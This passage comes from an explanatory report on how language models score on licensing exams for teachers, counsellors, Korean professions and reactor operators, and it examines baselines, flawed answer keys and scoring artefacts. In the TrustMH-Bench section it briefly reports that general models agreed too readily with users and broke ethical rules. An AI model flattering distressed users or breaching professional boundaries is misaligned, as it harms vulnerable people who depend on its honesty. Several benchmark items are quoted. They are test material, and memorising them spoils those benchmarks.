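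**Disputable answers.** Some of the remaining pedagogical errors may not be errors. One of the Chilean questions describes Rodrigo, a restless preschooler at a special language school who leaves his seat, hides his classmates' things and rarely finishes a task. The candidate must choose whether support should focus on the social, health, cognitive or emotional area. The official answer is cognitive, but I think an experienced teacher could defend social or emotional. The annotators had no category for a bad answer key. Li and colleagues removed some poor questions beforehand, according to *EDU 1.0*, the dataset's page on the website Hugging Face, but disputable answers are harder to spot than garbled questions.

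Li and colleagues also built a harder set, EDU-Verse, from 1,050 questions that at least one leading model got wrong. The leading models score within 12.6 points of each other on the full set of multiple-choice questions, but the spread grows to 37.1 points on EDU-Verse and their ranking changes. The ranking changes partly because EDU-Verse includes every question that the overall leader got wrong but only a sample of the other models' errors, which puts the leader at a disadvantage.

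### The 50% human baseline in Chile

EDU 1.0 has no human scores on its questions, but the Pedagogy Benchmark, which Lelièvre and colleagues released in June 2025, has an estimate of them for its own. Its questions come from exams that the Chilean Ministry of Education uses to decide how teachers advance in their careers. The researchers extracted 9,978 multiple-choice questions from 192 exam papers and translated them with GPT-4o-mini. They removed duplicates, and a teaching expert discarded questions that tested only subject knowledge or required knowledge of Chile. That left 920 questions on general pedagogy and 223 on special educational needs.

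Lelièvre and colleagues tested 97 models, which had to reply with a single letter. The best at the time was Gemini 2.5 Pro with 88.8%, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 87.9%. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 52.3%, and the weakest model got 28%, barely above guessing. They excluded any model that gave unreadable answers to more than 5% of the questions. The same rule would have caught some of LHMKE's strange counselling scores.

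Lelièvre and colleagues estimate that teachers would score about 50%. The ministry publishes only average scores for whole papers, based on more than 25,000 teachers between 2017 and 2021, so the researchers gave each question the average of the paper it came from. If teachers averaged 46% on a mathematics paper, for example, every question from that paper would count as one that 46% of teachers get right. The researchers tried four versions of this method, and all gave around 50%.

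Lelièvre and colleagues advise caution about this estimate. The average score on an exam paper includes the questions on subject knowledge that the benchmark left out, and teachers may find those easier or harder than the questions on teaching. Teachers also take only the paper for their own subject, so nobody has attempted the whole benchmark.

The choice of questions also favours the models. In an early trial, about 10% of the questions were each answered wrongly by at least 31 of 36 models. Lelièvre and colleagues inspected these questions, found flaws such as unclear wording or several defensible answers, and removed the questions from the set. This was reasonable, but the teachers' averages still include the flawed questions. If the best model had got all of them wrong, its score on the unfiltered set would have been about 80%.

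The exam helps sort working teachers into career levels, so it needs questions that many of them get wrong. An estimated average of 50% therefore does not mean that teachers know only half of what they need. That estimate would also put GPT-3.5 Turbo slightly above the average Chilean teacher, which is more a reason to doubt the estimate than evidence of the model's skill.

It is also unclear how much the benchmark measures knowledge of teaching. Models' scores on general pedagogy and on special educational needs have a correlation of 0.94, although the second requires specialist knowledge. Lelièvre and colleagues did not compare the scores with those on general knowledge tests, and they acknowledge that the benchmark may partly measure how good a model is at answering factual multiple-choice questions.

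### Seen questions, silent classrooms and pass marks

Contamination is a smaller worry for the June 2025 Chilean scores than for EDU 1.0. The Chilean exams were online only in Spanish, without the answers next to the questions, and no one had published the English version. The questions have since been available for download. On the dataset's page, *The Pedagogy Benchmark*, Lelièvre and colleagues ask users not to post examples online, but they cannot enforce this. They add new models to an online leaderboard, where it is hard to tell whether a newer model scored well because it had seen the questions.

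EDU 1.0 relies on past papers and preparation material that have circulated for years. Many of its American files carry the names of commercial test-preparation series such as Barron's, Kaplan and CliffsNotes. Li and colleagues do not report checking whether the questions were in the model's training data. Reasoning greatly improved the model's mathematics score, which suggests that it was working out the answers, since a memorised answer needs no reasoning. Reasoning did not improve its score on teaching principles, so there is no similar evidence against memorisation there.

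The interview stage of the Chinese exam loses the most when it is turned into a benchmark. A human candidate prepares a lesson, delivers it in front of examiners and answers their questions. The judges in EDU 1.0 see only text. They mark the structured interview on the four parts of the official scoring guide that can be judged from text, and the teaching demonstration on its objectives, organisation, explanations and adaptation to learners. A model's demonstration is therefore a lesson script, with no voice or gestures and no confused pupils to respond to.

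Li and colleagues decline to say whether any model would be certified. Their questions come from many editions of the exams and from practice books, so no candidate has taken them together as a single exam. The examining bodies also convert raw marks to other scales. China reports scores out of 120 and sets the pass mark at 70. Most Praxis tests use a scale from 100 to 200, on which 175 does not mean 75% of the marks, and each state chooses its own pass mark.

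Even so, a model that gets 95% of the multiple-choice questions right would very probably pass those papers. Passing is more impressive in some countries than in others. According to a *Summary Report* (2026) on the Praxis test of teaching principles for grades 7 to 12, 91% of 6,868 people scored at least 157, and the median was 175. In the *Summary Report* (2026) for kindergarten to grade 6, 88% of 8,773 people scored at least 160. Both reports count each person's best attempt. Li and colleagues cite a pass rate of only about 25% for the Chinese exam.

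## Can models pass counselling exams, and can they counsel?

Counselling produced the strangest results in LHMKE, where one of the best models scored 7.4 out of 100, less than blind guessing would earn. Models have since mostly scored much higher on several other sets of counselling questions, and some of those results help explain the low scores in LHMKE. Far fewer studies have looked at a counsellor's actual work, which is largely talking with the same people over weeks or months.

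### What the exams contain

China ran a national exam for psychological counsellors from 2003 to 2017, with three levels starting at Level 3. By 2017, nearly 1.5 million people had taken it and more than 600,000 had passed, according to an article that year on the news site Huanqiu.

One Level 3 case question describes an unmarried 28-year-old office worker. For two months he has brooded over pointless matters, such as whether to use more or less water when washing fruit. He thinks this is unnecessary but can't stop. He washes his clothes again and again until he believes they are clean. Lately he thinks of jumping whenever he crosses a footbridge, which frightens him so much that he avoids them. He sleeps badly and loses his temper over small things. The candidate must pick his core psychological problem from low mood, inner conflict, pessimism and depression, or hostility.

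The official answer is inner conflict, presumably because the man is fighting thoughts he considers senseless. To choose it, a candidate only has to know the exam's vocabulary. Many clinicians would first think of obsessive-compulsive disorder, which is not among the options, and would want to hear more about the footbridge. Chinese law bars counsellors from diagnosing or treating mental disorders, so the best response to this man may be to refer him to a hospital.

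American counsellors take one of two exams, depending on the state. The National Counselor Examination (NCE) covers knowledge of the whole field. *PsychCounsel-Bench* (Zeng, 2025) gives an example of an NCE-style question. Juanita's peers like her because she is sociable, relaxed and energetic, and the candidate must place her on the two personality dimensions proposed by the psychologist Hans Eysenck. The correct answer is that she is extroverted and stable. Anyone who has learned Eysenck's theory can answer this, and the adjectives allow a good guess even without it.

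The National Clinical Mental Health Counseling Examination (NCMHCE), which New York requires, consists of case studies. Candidates must identify and diagnose a client's difficulties and plan treatment, according to CCE's *National Clinical Mental Health Counseling Examination*. In one practice exam question, the counsellor does not share the client's religious views and must choose the most helpful way to handle this. The right answer is to keep assessing how one's own beliefs may affect the counselling.

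### China's national exam ended in 2017

China withdrew its counsellor qualification in 2017, when the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security published a catalogue of 140 national qualifications and forbade anyone to award one outside it. The catalogue includes teachers, public accountants, fire engineers and tax practitioners, whose exams all appear in LHMKE, but not counsellors. The news agency Xinhua reported in August 2021 that the government had held no unified counsellor exam since the withdrawal.

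Private training firms filled the gap. Xinhua's reporters found some that promised a certificate in two to three months, sometimes to people with no background in psychology. One salesperson said the firm's exam was mostly multiple choice and that its predictions of the questions were right more than 85% of the time.

The Chinese Association for Mental Health issued a more serious replacement in November 2025, a standard for evaluating counsellors' competence that has been in force since March 2026. However, the 2017 notice bars associations from putting words like "national" or "professional qualification" on their certificates.

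A model that passes the old Chinese exam has therefore met a standard for a title the state no longer awards. The bigger problem for benchmarks is that nobody writes new exam papers. If an exam is still held, researchers can check for contamination by testing a model on a paper that candidates sat after the model's training ended. Every official Chinese counselling paper is older than ChatGPT, and many have been online for a decade.

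*CPsyExam* includes some precautions against memorisation. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues built it with some questions from books and many from mock exams, shuffled the answer options, and kept 4,102 questions unpublished. Shuffling stops a model from relying on a memorised answer letter, but not from recognising the text of the right answer.

### Why GPT-4 scored 11% on select-all questions

CPsyExam draws on about 22,000 psychology questions from four Chinese exam systems: the counsellor exam, the teacher exam, the postgraduate entrance exam and the self-study exams for adults. Its teacher questions are about educational psychology, such as which psychologist divided learning objectives into six levels (Benjamin Bloom). They have little in common with the essays and general knowledge in LHMKE's teacher paper.

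Zhao and colleagues tested models without examples and with five solved ones. GPT-4 had the highest average score, followed by ChatGLM-Turbo, a Chinese model.

| Question type | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, five examples | ChatGLM-Turbo, no examples | ChatGLM-Turbo, five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-choice, knowledge | 76.6% | 78.6% | 63.3% | 73.9% |
| Single-choice, case | 60.3% | 64.2% | 69.0% | 65.3% |
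| Select-all, knowledge | 10.8% | 43.8% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Select-all, case | 13.0% | 39.5% | 20.5% | 42.5% |

GPT-4 scored 10.8% on select-all knowledge questions, barely above the one in 11 (9%) expected from guessing. Giving it five examples quadrupled that score. The examples probably showed it that these questions need several letters. It can't have learned much psychology from them, because its single-choice score rose by only two points.

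GPT-4's 44% on select-all questions, when given examples, could reflect much the same level of knowledge as its 79% on single-choice questions. A select-all question with four options requires four yes-or-no judgements. A model that gets each one right 81% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right 43% of the time (0.81 to the fourth power).

Some smaller models did far worse than random guessing, which would get about 70 of the 781 select-all knowledge questions right. Without examples in the prompt, Yi-6B got two right (0.26%) and MindChat-1.8B got none. These models almost certainly named only one letter per question. The same error may have contributed to the oddly low counselling scores in LHMKE.

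CPsyExam breaks down scores by exam only in a chart of single-choice results. Zhao and colleagues concluded from this chart that GPT-4 had the firmest grasp of psychological knowledge on all four exams, including counselling. GPT-4 was weaker on case questions, especially those that required reasoning about a cause or applying a method. But ChatGLM-Turbo, when given no examples, did better on case questions than on knowledge questions. The case questions were thus not harder for models in general, and GPT-4's 16-point gap between the two types may reflect GPT-4 more than the difficulty of case work.

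Extra training on psychology made surprisingly little difference. Zhao and colleagues trained ChatGLM2-6B on more than 11,000 of their exam questions. Its score on select-all knowledge questions rose from 9.9% to 21.9%, but its score on single-choice knowledge questions rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%, and it didn't improve on single-choice case questions. MeChat, a version of the same model that other developers had trained on counselling conversations, scored 50.2% on single-choice knowledge questions, about the same as the original model.

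CPsyExam also has written questions, and GPT-4 marked the answers. Certified Chinese counsellors marked three models' answers to 20 of these questions, and Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 with GPT-4's marks. The three pairs of average scores have exactly the same correlation, so it was probably calculated from only three data points. GPT-4 was 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100 more generous than the counsellors, a much smaller gap than in LHMKE.

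### How much does the official textbook help?

Another way to find out what a model lacks is to give it reference material. In 2025, Chinese researchers tested Baidu's ERNIE-3.5 model on 1,096 questions from the Level 3 exam. It answered 45.8% correctly without the official guidebook and 59.6% with it.

That is about 150 more right answers, so the book fixed roughly a quarter of the 594 questions ERNIE-3.5 had got wrong. On those questions, the model had either lacked the knowledge or remembered it differently from the examiners. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that models of that generation had gaps in specialised knowledge.

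Over 440 wrong answers remain unexplained. Some may come from the search step returning passages on the wrong topic. Others may come from select-all questions on which the model knew most of the options, or from case questions, where the guidebook explains what inner conflict is but not whether a particular man has it. Telling these causes apart would require a second run in which a person picks the right page for every question. If the score then rose to 90%, the problem would be the search step, but if it stayed near 60%, the problem would be how the model applies what it reads.

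### The American exams

Zeng collected 2,252 single-choice questions from public practice material for the NCE, had a GPT model reword them, and asked people with a background in psychology to check the reworded questions and write some new ones. The real exam's pass mark is around 70%.

GPT-4o scored 94.4%, Llama 3.3 70B 91.2% and Gemma 3 27B 88.6%. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2022 to 2023, scored 82.5%. The small models' scores do not support Zeng's conclusion that only the strongest models meet the standard and that small ones are incapable of this kind of reasoning.

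Four of them (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and two small versions of DeepSeek-R1) have the same accuracy, 26.20%, and the same weighted precision, 6.86%. Precision for an answer option is the share of a model's choices of that option that were right. Weighted precision averages this over all the options, weighting each by how often it is the right answer.

Suppose a model picks the same option on every question, and that option is right 26.20% of the time. Its precision is 26.20% on that option and zero on the others. The option's weight is also 26.20%, so the weighted precision is 0.2620 × 0.2620 = 0.0686, which matches the reported figure to the last digit. The third measure, F1, combines precision with the share of right answers found. On the same assumption it is 10.88%, which also matches the reported figure.

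So the four models, or the program that read their replies, chose the same option 2,252 times, and their scores don't measure their knowledge of counselling. Two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, passed with 73.7% and 70.7%. Repeated choice of one option probably also explains why, in CPsyExam, Qwen models with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters all scored 24.99% on single-choice knowledge questions.

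Zeng also writes that models remain notably behind expert professionals but, as with LHMKE, no professionals answered the questions.

The case-based exam is harder for models. Nguyen, Taher and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Align with Core Mental Health Counseling Competencies?*, collected 1,612 questions on 138 cases from mock NCMHCE papers. The real pass mark varies, so they used 63%, an average of earlier pass marks. Six of the 22 models they tested passed without being shown solved examples. GPT-4o scored highest, at 78.0%, and Llama 3 70B scored 71.7%.

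GPT-4o scored 16 points lower on this exam than on Zeng's questions. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 70B dropped 14 points, from a pass to a narrow fail. These drops are a little less serious because the examiners also expect less of human candidates on this exam and set a lower pass mark.

Part of the drop may come from the mock papers themselves. The answer key for one question gives the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, as the best tool for a comprehensive evaluation of the client's cognitive and emotional functioning. It may have been the best option available, but a knowledgeable candidate would hesitate. In another question, the counsellor's treatment facility is closing in six months, and the key gives writing a newspaper editorial in favour of affordable treatment as the ethically appropriate action.

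Nguyen and colleagues say GPT-4o is well below expert level, which they set at 90% based on human experts' results on medical question sets. No counsellor took their test, and with answer keys like these, a good counsellor might not reach 90% either.

They also sorted the questions into five competencies and reported that models do well at intake, assessment and diagnosis, and struggle with "core counseling attributes", meaning the behaviours and traits of an effective counsellor. This is the finding people are most likely to remember, because it fits the common belief that machines can diagnose but not empathise. But the score for core counselling attributes is based on only 23 questions, so one more right answer raises it by more than four points, and for a model that gets 60% right the margin of error is about 20 points.

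The sorting of questions by skill is also unreliable. Two psychiatrists labelled all 1,612 questions and disagreed on 767, nearly half, so a licensed counsellor had to break the ties. If experts can't agree on which skill a question tests, the separate scores for each skill don't mean much.

Medical training made the models slightly worse, just as training on counselling conversations had made MeChat worse. In 10 of 13 pairs, the model with extra medical training scored lower than the general model it was built from, and the average loss was about four points.

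### Newer models, and the psychologists' exam

GPT-4o, the top scorer on both American question sets, came out in May 2024. The frontier models of 2026 are much stronger on nearly every written test, and there is no reason to expect them to fail a counselling exam. Researchers seem to have lost interest in testing this. Most of the 2026 work on models and mental health uses conversations, and any exam questions are a small part of it. The knowledge part of Xiong, Wang and colleagues' *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), for example, takes its questions from the American medical licensing exam.

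Psychologists in the United States and Canada take a different exam, the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology (EPPP). ASPPB's *Psychology Licensing Exam Scores by Doctoral Program* (2025) has good data on people who took it for the first time between 2020 and 2024. The passing score is 500 on the exam's own scale. There is little evidence on models. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot ("CapyEngine") for Mental Disorders* compared ChatGPT-4o with mental health professionals on 35 case questions, but only five were from the EPPP, so a single answer changes the score on those questions by 20 percentage points.

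The first part of the EPPP tests knowledge, and ASPPB, the association of licensing boards that owns the exam, developed a second part to test practical skills. In 2022 it told the boards that they would lose access to the first part unless they adopted both by January 2026. Several states resisted, and California passed a law in 2023 that changed when its candidates could sit the exams. The association then dropped the requirement, as Psychotherapy Notes reported in *ASPPB gives up on requiring Psychology licensing boards to use the EPPP Part 2*. The boards therefore largely leave it to supervisors, who see trainees at work, to check the trainees' skills. A model has no such supervisor, so researchers have had to find other ways to judge its counselling.

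### What clinicians make of the answers

The simplest way to test whether models can counsel is to have clinicians read what they write. For *CounselBench*, 100 mental health professionals made 2,000 evaluations of answers to questions that patients had posted on an online forum. The answers came from GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini and therapists who had replied on the forum. The professionals rated each answer on six aspects of quality and marked the passages that worried them.

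The professionals often rated the models' answers above those of the online therapists. But they also frequently flagged the models' answers for safety, most often because a model had given medical advice that a counsellor has no authority to give. When they criticised quality, they typically said the advice was too general and paid too little attention to the particular person.

The comparison somewhat favours the models, because therapists who answer strangers on a forum, unpaid and in their spare time, write less than a model does and probably take less care than they would with a client. But it does show that a single written reply from a 2024 model could satisfy professionals at least as well as the free human advice people found online.

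The same project found that model judges overrated the models' answers and missed safety problems that the professionals had caught. This is worrying because most large tests of models' counselling depend on such judges.

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) takes 610 conversations about mental health from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. A reply earns points for each criterion it meets and can lose points for doing something harmful. Three judges mark every reply, and the score is the total points divided by the maximum possible.

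| Model | All 610 conversations | 119 hard conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.627 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.624 | 0.404 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.620 | 0.415 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.591 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.512 | 0.221 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.176 | 0.000 |

The three leading models are tied within the margin of error of about ±0.02. There is no pass mark, and a good counsellor would not necessarily mention everything on a physician's list, so a score of 0.62 is neither a pass nor a fail.

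GPT-3.5 Turbo beat the NCE's pass mark by 12 points in Zeng's test, but it scored zero on the hard conversations, with a margin of error of zero. The scoring rules raise negative averages to zero, so its replies probably lost more points than they gained. A model can therefore pass a counselling exam and still answer troubled people badly. Newer models have improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo far more in these conversations than they could have on the exam, where its score left less than 18 points to gain.

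### A trial with real clients

Ratings of replies don't show whether anyone gets better. In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model that was further trained on therapy conversations written by experts. The 210 participants were adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

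Among people with depression, Therabot's users improved by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point symptom questionnaire over four weeks, compared with 2.6 points for those on the waiting list. Four weeks later, the improvements were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Users with anxiety improved by 2.3 points on their questionnaire, while those on the waiting list hardly changed. Participants spent an average of more than six hours with Therabot and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

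The Therabot trial is the strongest evidence in favour of counselling by models, and the size of the effect is respectable, but the comparison was with people on a waiting list. They knew they were getting no treatment, and any friendly daily attention might have produced part of the difference of about 3.5 points. A group with human therapists would have shown how Therabot compares with a counsellor, and a group with an ordinary chatbot would have shown whether the special training mattered.

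The researchers also read Therabot's messages and contacted participants who seemed to be at risk or had received an inappropriate response. So the trial tested a chatbot supervised by staff. Most people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot don't have that supervision.

### Trust, risk and follow-up

Each NCMHCE case gives the candidate the client's background, presenting problem and mental status examination results, which someone else has already elicited and written down. A real client may come in about poor sleep and not mention his drinking until the fourth session, once he trusts the counsellor. Earning that trust is a large part of the job, and a written exam starts after that work is done.

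This is why human counsellors practise so much during training. Zhong Jie, a psychologist at Peking University, told Xinhua that a qualified counsellor needs 250 hours of clinical practice and 200 hours of supervision, on top of more than 30 courses. A supervisor can notice that a trainee changes the subject whenever a client cries, which would not show up in an exam score.

Tests of models have begun to cover several sessions. *PsychEval* (2026) simulates the whole course of counselling, from assessment through diagnosis to treatment, because earlier benchmarks had treated these as separate tasks. Its clients are simulated too, though, and they hold things back only if they are designed to. Therabot's participants did report a good relationship with it, but four weeks is short, and any who stopped trusting it could have stopped writing.

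Noticing risk is easier to test. Xiong and colleagues split the task into two steps. A model first has to recognise a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or drug withdrawal, and rate the severity of any suicide risk on a five-level version of the Columbia scale, which clinicians use for this purpose. It then has to move from ordinary support to urgent help or a referral, and a model judge rates this response from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

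They tested six general models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six that developers had specialised for mental health or medicine. None did well on all eight qualities measured, which also include privacy, fairness and ethics. The general models were good at most tasks but tended to agree too readily with users and broke ethical rules. The specialised ones held decent conversations but were clearly weaker at handling risk and keeping professional boundaries, so someone choosing a counselling chatbot by how warm it sounds could easily pick one with these weaknesses.

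A counsellor may also know that friendship with a client is off limits and still drift into it over months of small favours. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026) tests knowledge of the rules separately from adherence to them. It combines multiple-choice questions, 63 of them sample questions from Australia's psychology exam, with open questions in which a patient, a trainee or a worried parent asks for something that may be improper. Only the open questions can identify a model that knows a rule but breaks it when asked for help.

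Follow-up is the hardest to test. If the man who thinks of jumping off footbridges misses his next appointment, a counsellor will phone him, and may call a relative or the hospital if he doesn't answer. A model can only do that if its developer has given it a way to contact people and someone has decided when it should do so. Staff in the Dartmouth trial did the follow-up themselves.

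## Why do models pass some licensing exams and fail others?

The results for teaching and counselling come from separate studies with different models and prompts, so they can't show whether models struggle with a profession or only with a particular test. The KMMLU-Pro benchmark covers 14 professions and scores them all the same way. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, built it from 2,822 multiple-choice questions from exams for legally required Korean licences, including those for doctors, lawyers and accountants. Most models passed in medicine and failed in law and tax.

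### Fourteen licences and their pass rules

Hong and colleagues downloaded the most recent exam papers from government websites because the older KMMLU benchmark, scraped from the web, contained errors and duplicates. GPT-4o converted the files to text, and 23 annotators corrected the result. They described images in words where they could, and dropped the remaining questions with images and any question with more than one accepted answer.

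For most licences, a candidate needs an average of at least 60% and at least 40% in every subject. The exam for judicial scriveners, who prepare documents for courts and registries, has only the 40% subject minimum. The bar exam passes a fixed proportion of candidates, taken from the top scorers, so Hong and colleagues used its usual cut-off of about 54%. Some licences have later stages with written answers, which KMMLU-Pro leaves out, so a "pass" covers only the multiple-choice part.

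The table shows eight of the 14 licences.

| Licence | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 92.7% | 96.7% | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Pharmacist | 93.4% | 94.1% | 93.0% | 89.7% |
| Doctor of Korean medicine | 76.4% | 83.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| Public accountant | 78.9% | 75.5% | 66.8% | 61.1% |
| Labour attorney | 77.4% | 71.6% | 61.5% | 62.3% |
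| Tax accountant | 70.2% | 67.2% | 60.5% | 56.7% |
| Lawyer | 56.0% | 49.3% | 38.0% | 41.3% |
| Judicial scrivener | 50.0% | 54.6% | 45.5% | 38.4% |
| All questions | 77.7% | 78.1% | 71.3% | 68.1% |
| Exams passed (of 14) | 12 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed two more exams than o1. Hong and colleagues note that no model passed the judicial scrivener or public accountant exam, so these must be the two exams Claude failed. Claude averaged 78.9% on the public accountant exam, so under the pass rule it must have failed by scoring below 40% in one subject.

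o1 failed the same two exams and the bar exam, where it fell five points short of the cut-off. It averaged at least 65% on the other 11, so its fourth failure must also come from a subject minimum. GPT-4.1 passed ten exams as well, with an accuracy five points below o1's.

### Failing the pharmacist exam with 90%

Llama 4 Maverick, o3-mini and Qwen3-235B all scored above 85% on the pharmacist exam but failed it because they fell below the minimum score in the subject that covers pharmacy law.

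Maverick answered 243 of 271 questions correctly (89.7%). If 20 of those questions were about law, it could have got only 7 of them right (35%) and 236 of the other 251 (94%). In that case, one more right answer on law would have been enough to pass the pharmacist exam, while 10 more on pharmacology would have made no difference.

The rule makes sense for people, since someone who knows every drug interaction but not who may dispense opioids is a danger to customers. But it adds a lot of noise to comparisons between models. A model that gets half of such law questions right on average would still score 7 or fewer out of 20 about one time in eight. The difference between 10 and 12 passes may therefore come from a handful of questions, so the scores by licence are a better guide to what models find hard.

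### Is the problem Korean content?

Hong and colleagues favour the explanation that medicine is much the same everywhere, while law varies by country. One of their sample questions, from the accountancy exam, shows how a question can mix general and country-specific knowledge. The candidate must pick the true statement about a stock split under an article of Korea's Commercial Act. Anyone who knows what a stock split is, in any country, can reject three of the five options: that the number of shares stays the same, that the face value per share does not fall, and that the company's capital rises. The other two are that a split needs a special resolution of the shareholders, which is the right answer, and that it takes effect when a shareholder hands in the old certificates. Choosing between these takes some knowledge of Korean company law, or a good guess from foreign law.

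To test the explanation, Hong and colleagues compared four models' scores on KMMLU-Pro with their scores on American exam questions translated into Korean for OpenAI. The gap was small in medicine and large in law. This fits the explanation, but the two sets of law questions may also differ in difficulty, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the country.

Their results allow a cleaner comparison between two models of the same size, EXAONE 4.0 32B from the Korean company LG and Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. With reasoning switched off, EXAONE scored 4 to 8 points higher on all four law exams. In medicine it scored no higher on any of the five exams and was about 8 points behind on the one for herb pharmacists. Both models answered identical questions, so difficulty can't explain why EXAONE led in law but not in medicine. A developer that trains on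 more Korean text would expect its gains to be in subjects specific to Korea, such as law.

The Korean language itself seems to be a minor obstacle. Most models did about as well with instructions in Korean as in English. The big exception, Llama 4 Scout, fell from 58% to 29% because it ended its replies with an English phrase instead of the requested one, the kind of formatting failure that distorted results on LHMKE.

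In 2024, *Performance of ChatGPT on Chinese national medical licensing examinations* reported that ChatGPT had failed China's exams for physicians, pharmacists and nurses, partly because its training text was mostly English and it was unfamiliar with Chinese law and health policy. Later models handle the medical content well. According to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four reasoning models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's medical exam.

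Health licensing exams can also test local law. One of the four subjects on China's pharmacist exam is administration and regulation (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026, *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*). A model can know all the pharmacology and still face the Korean problem in that subject.

Where a subject comes from evidently doesn't fully explain how well models do on its exam. The four models in the table scored 13 to 16 points lower on the exam for traditional Korean medicine, a very local subject, than on the physician exam. But they scored between 91% and 95% on the exam for herb pharmacists, which is also about traditional medicine.

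### What longer reasoning adds

Too little reasoning does not seem to explain every failure. When Hong and colleagues let Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at increasing length, both models became more accurate overall but gained almost nothing on the judicial scrivener and herb pharmacist exams.

They also compared 11 pairs of models with and without reasoning. The table shows two of the pairs. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek V3.

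| Licence | DeepSeek V3 → R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customs broker | 47.8% → 69.2% | 67.9% → 75.5% |
| Tax accountant | 42.4% → 60.5% | 64.3% → 70.2% |
| Public accountant | 50.0% → 66.8% | 68.3% → 78.9% |
| Physician | 84.7% → 92.7% | 93.3% → 92.7% |
| Lawyer | 36.0% → 38.0% | 53.3% → 56.0% |
| Judicial scrivener | 38.9% → 45.5% | 55.6% → 50.0% |

Reasoning produced a statistically significant gain in nine of the 11 pairs on the accountancy exam, but in only one on the scrivener exam. In that pair, a tiny model rose from 19% to 25%, about the level of guessing. The two exams have nearly the same number of questions, so sample size doesn't explain the difference.

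Accountancy involves calculation, and a model that works through a consolidated balance sheet line by line can catch its own mistakes. But it has to recall how many days a Korean registry allows for a filing, because it can't work that out by reasoning.

The customs and tax exams complicate this, since both are full of Korean rules, yet R1 gained as much on them as in accountancy. Some of those gains probably come from calculating duties and taxes. Others may come from deciding which remembered rule applies, which takes reasoning as well as memory.

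Models have little room left to improve on medical licensing exams. *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China’s National Medical Licensing Examination* reports average scores of 91.2% for R1 and 91.1% for V3.

### Why rare facts are hard to recall

Training may explain why a Korean filing deadline is harder for a model to remember than the symptoms of diabetes. At each point in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 4.6 if *p* is 1% and 0.1 if *p* is 90%. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty.

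Each adjustment during training is tiny, and the model uses the same parameters for everything else it reads. A fact that appears on two web pages leads to a couple of small adjustments, which later text may partly undo. The fact that untreated diabetes causes thirst appears on many thousands of pages, and they all adjust the parameters in the same direction.

A fact that is repeated often in training text also appears in more varied wording. Nurses, patients and textbook writers describe thirst in different words, so the model learns to produce the fact in response to many prompts. If a registry rule appears only in the wording of the statute, the model may complete the statute correctly but fail to use the rule in an exam question about a widow who wants to transfer a flat.

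Models can also confuse one country's rules with another's. Nearly every country has a time limit for contesting a will or appealing against a tax bill, and the sentences that state these limits look alike except for the number. A model that has read far more about American limits than Korean ones may give the American number on a Korean exam.

Amendments to the law make this worse. Suppose a legislature extends a deadline from 30 days to 60, and the training text contains 950 pages with the old figure and 50 with the new one. A model that reflected those proportions would give the old figure a probability of 95%, and a sensible examiner will include that figure among the wrong options.

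None of the exam studies counted how often the tested facts occur in training text, so the evidence for this account is indirect. One way to test it is to give the model the right document, which should correct the answer if the model lacks only the fact. Access to the official guidebook for China's counsellor exam corrected only about a quarter of one model's errors, but the search step may have returned the wrong pages.

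### The reactor operator exam

Nuclear engineering is a good field for testing how a scarcity of public documents affects models, because much of what operators read is in vendor manuals and plant procedures that never reach the open web. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. They used 697 four-option questions from 14 exams that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set between 2015 and 2021. The pass mark is 80%, with no rounding up.

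They tried two remedies. One was retrieval, in which a keyword search picks four passages from government handbooks on reactor physics and engineering and adds them to the prompt. The other was fine-tuning, or further training, on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question banks, with step-by-step explanations that a stronger model wrote.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Papers passed (of 14) |
| --- | --- | --- |
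| Unmodified | 51.9% | 0 |
| With retrieval | 62.3–64.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 77.6–79.8% | 5–8 |

The ranges cover two ways of cutting the handbooks into passages. With fixed-length passages, fine-tuning alone added 23.7 points and retrieval alone added 10.3, but together they added 27.8, less than the sum of 34. The practice questions and the handbooks evidently supplied some of the same knowledge.

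The best version's eight passes are about what chance would produce, since a model that gets 79.8% of such questions right in the long run will score at least 80% on a 50-question test slightly more than half the time. Hwang and colleagues therefore don't claim that it passes the exam.

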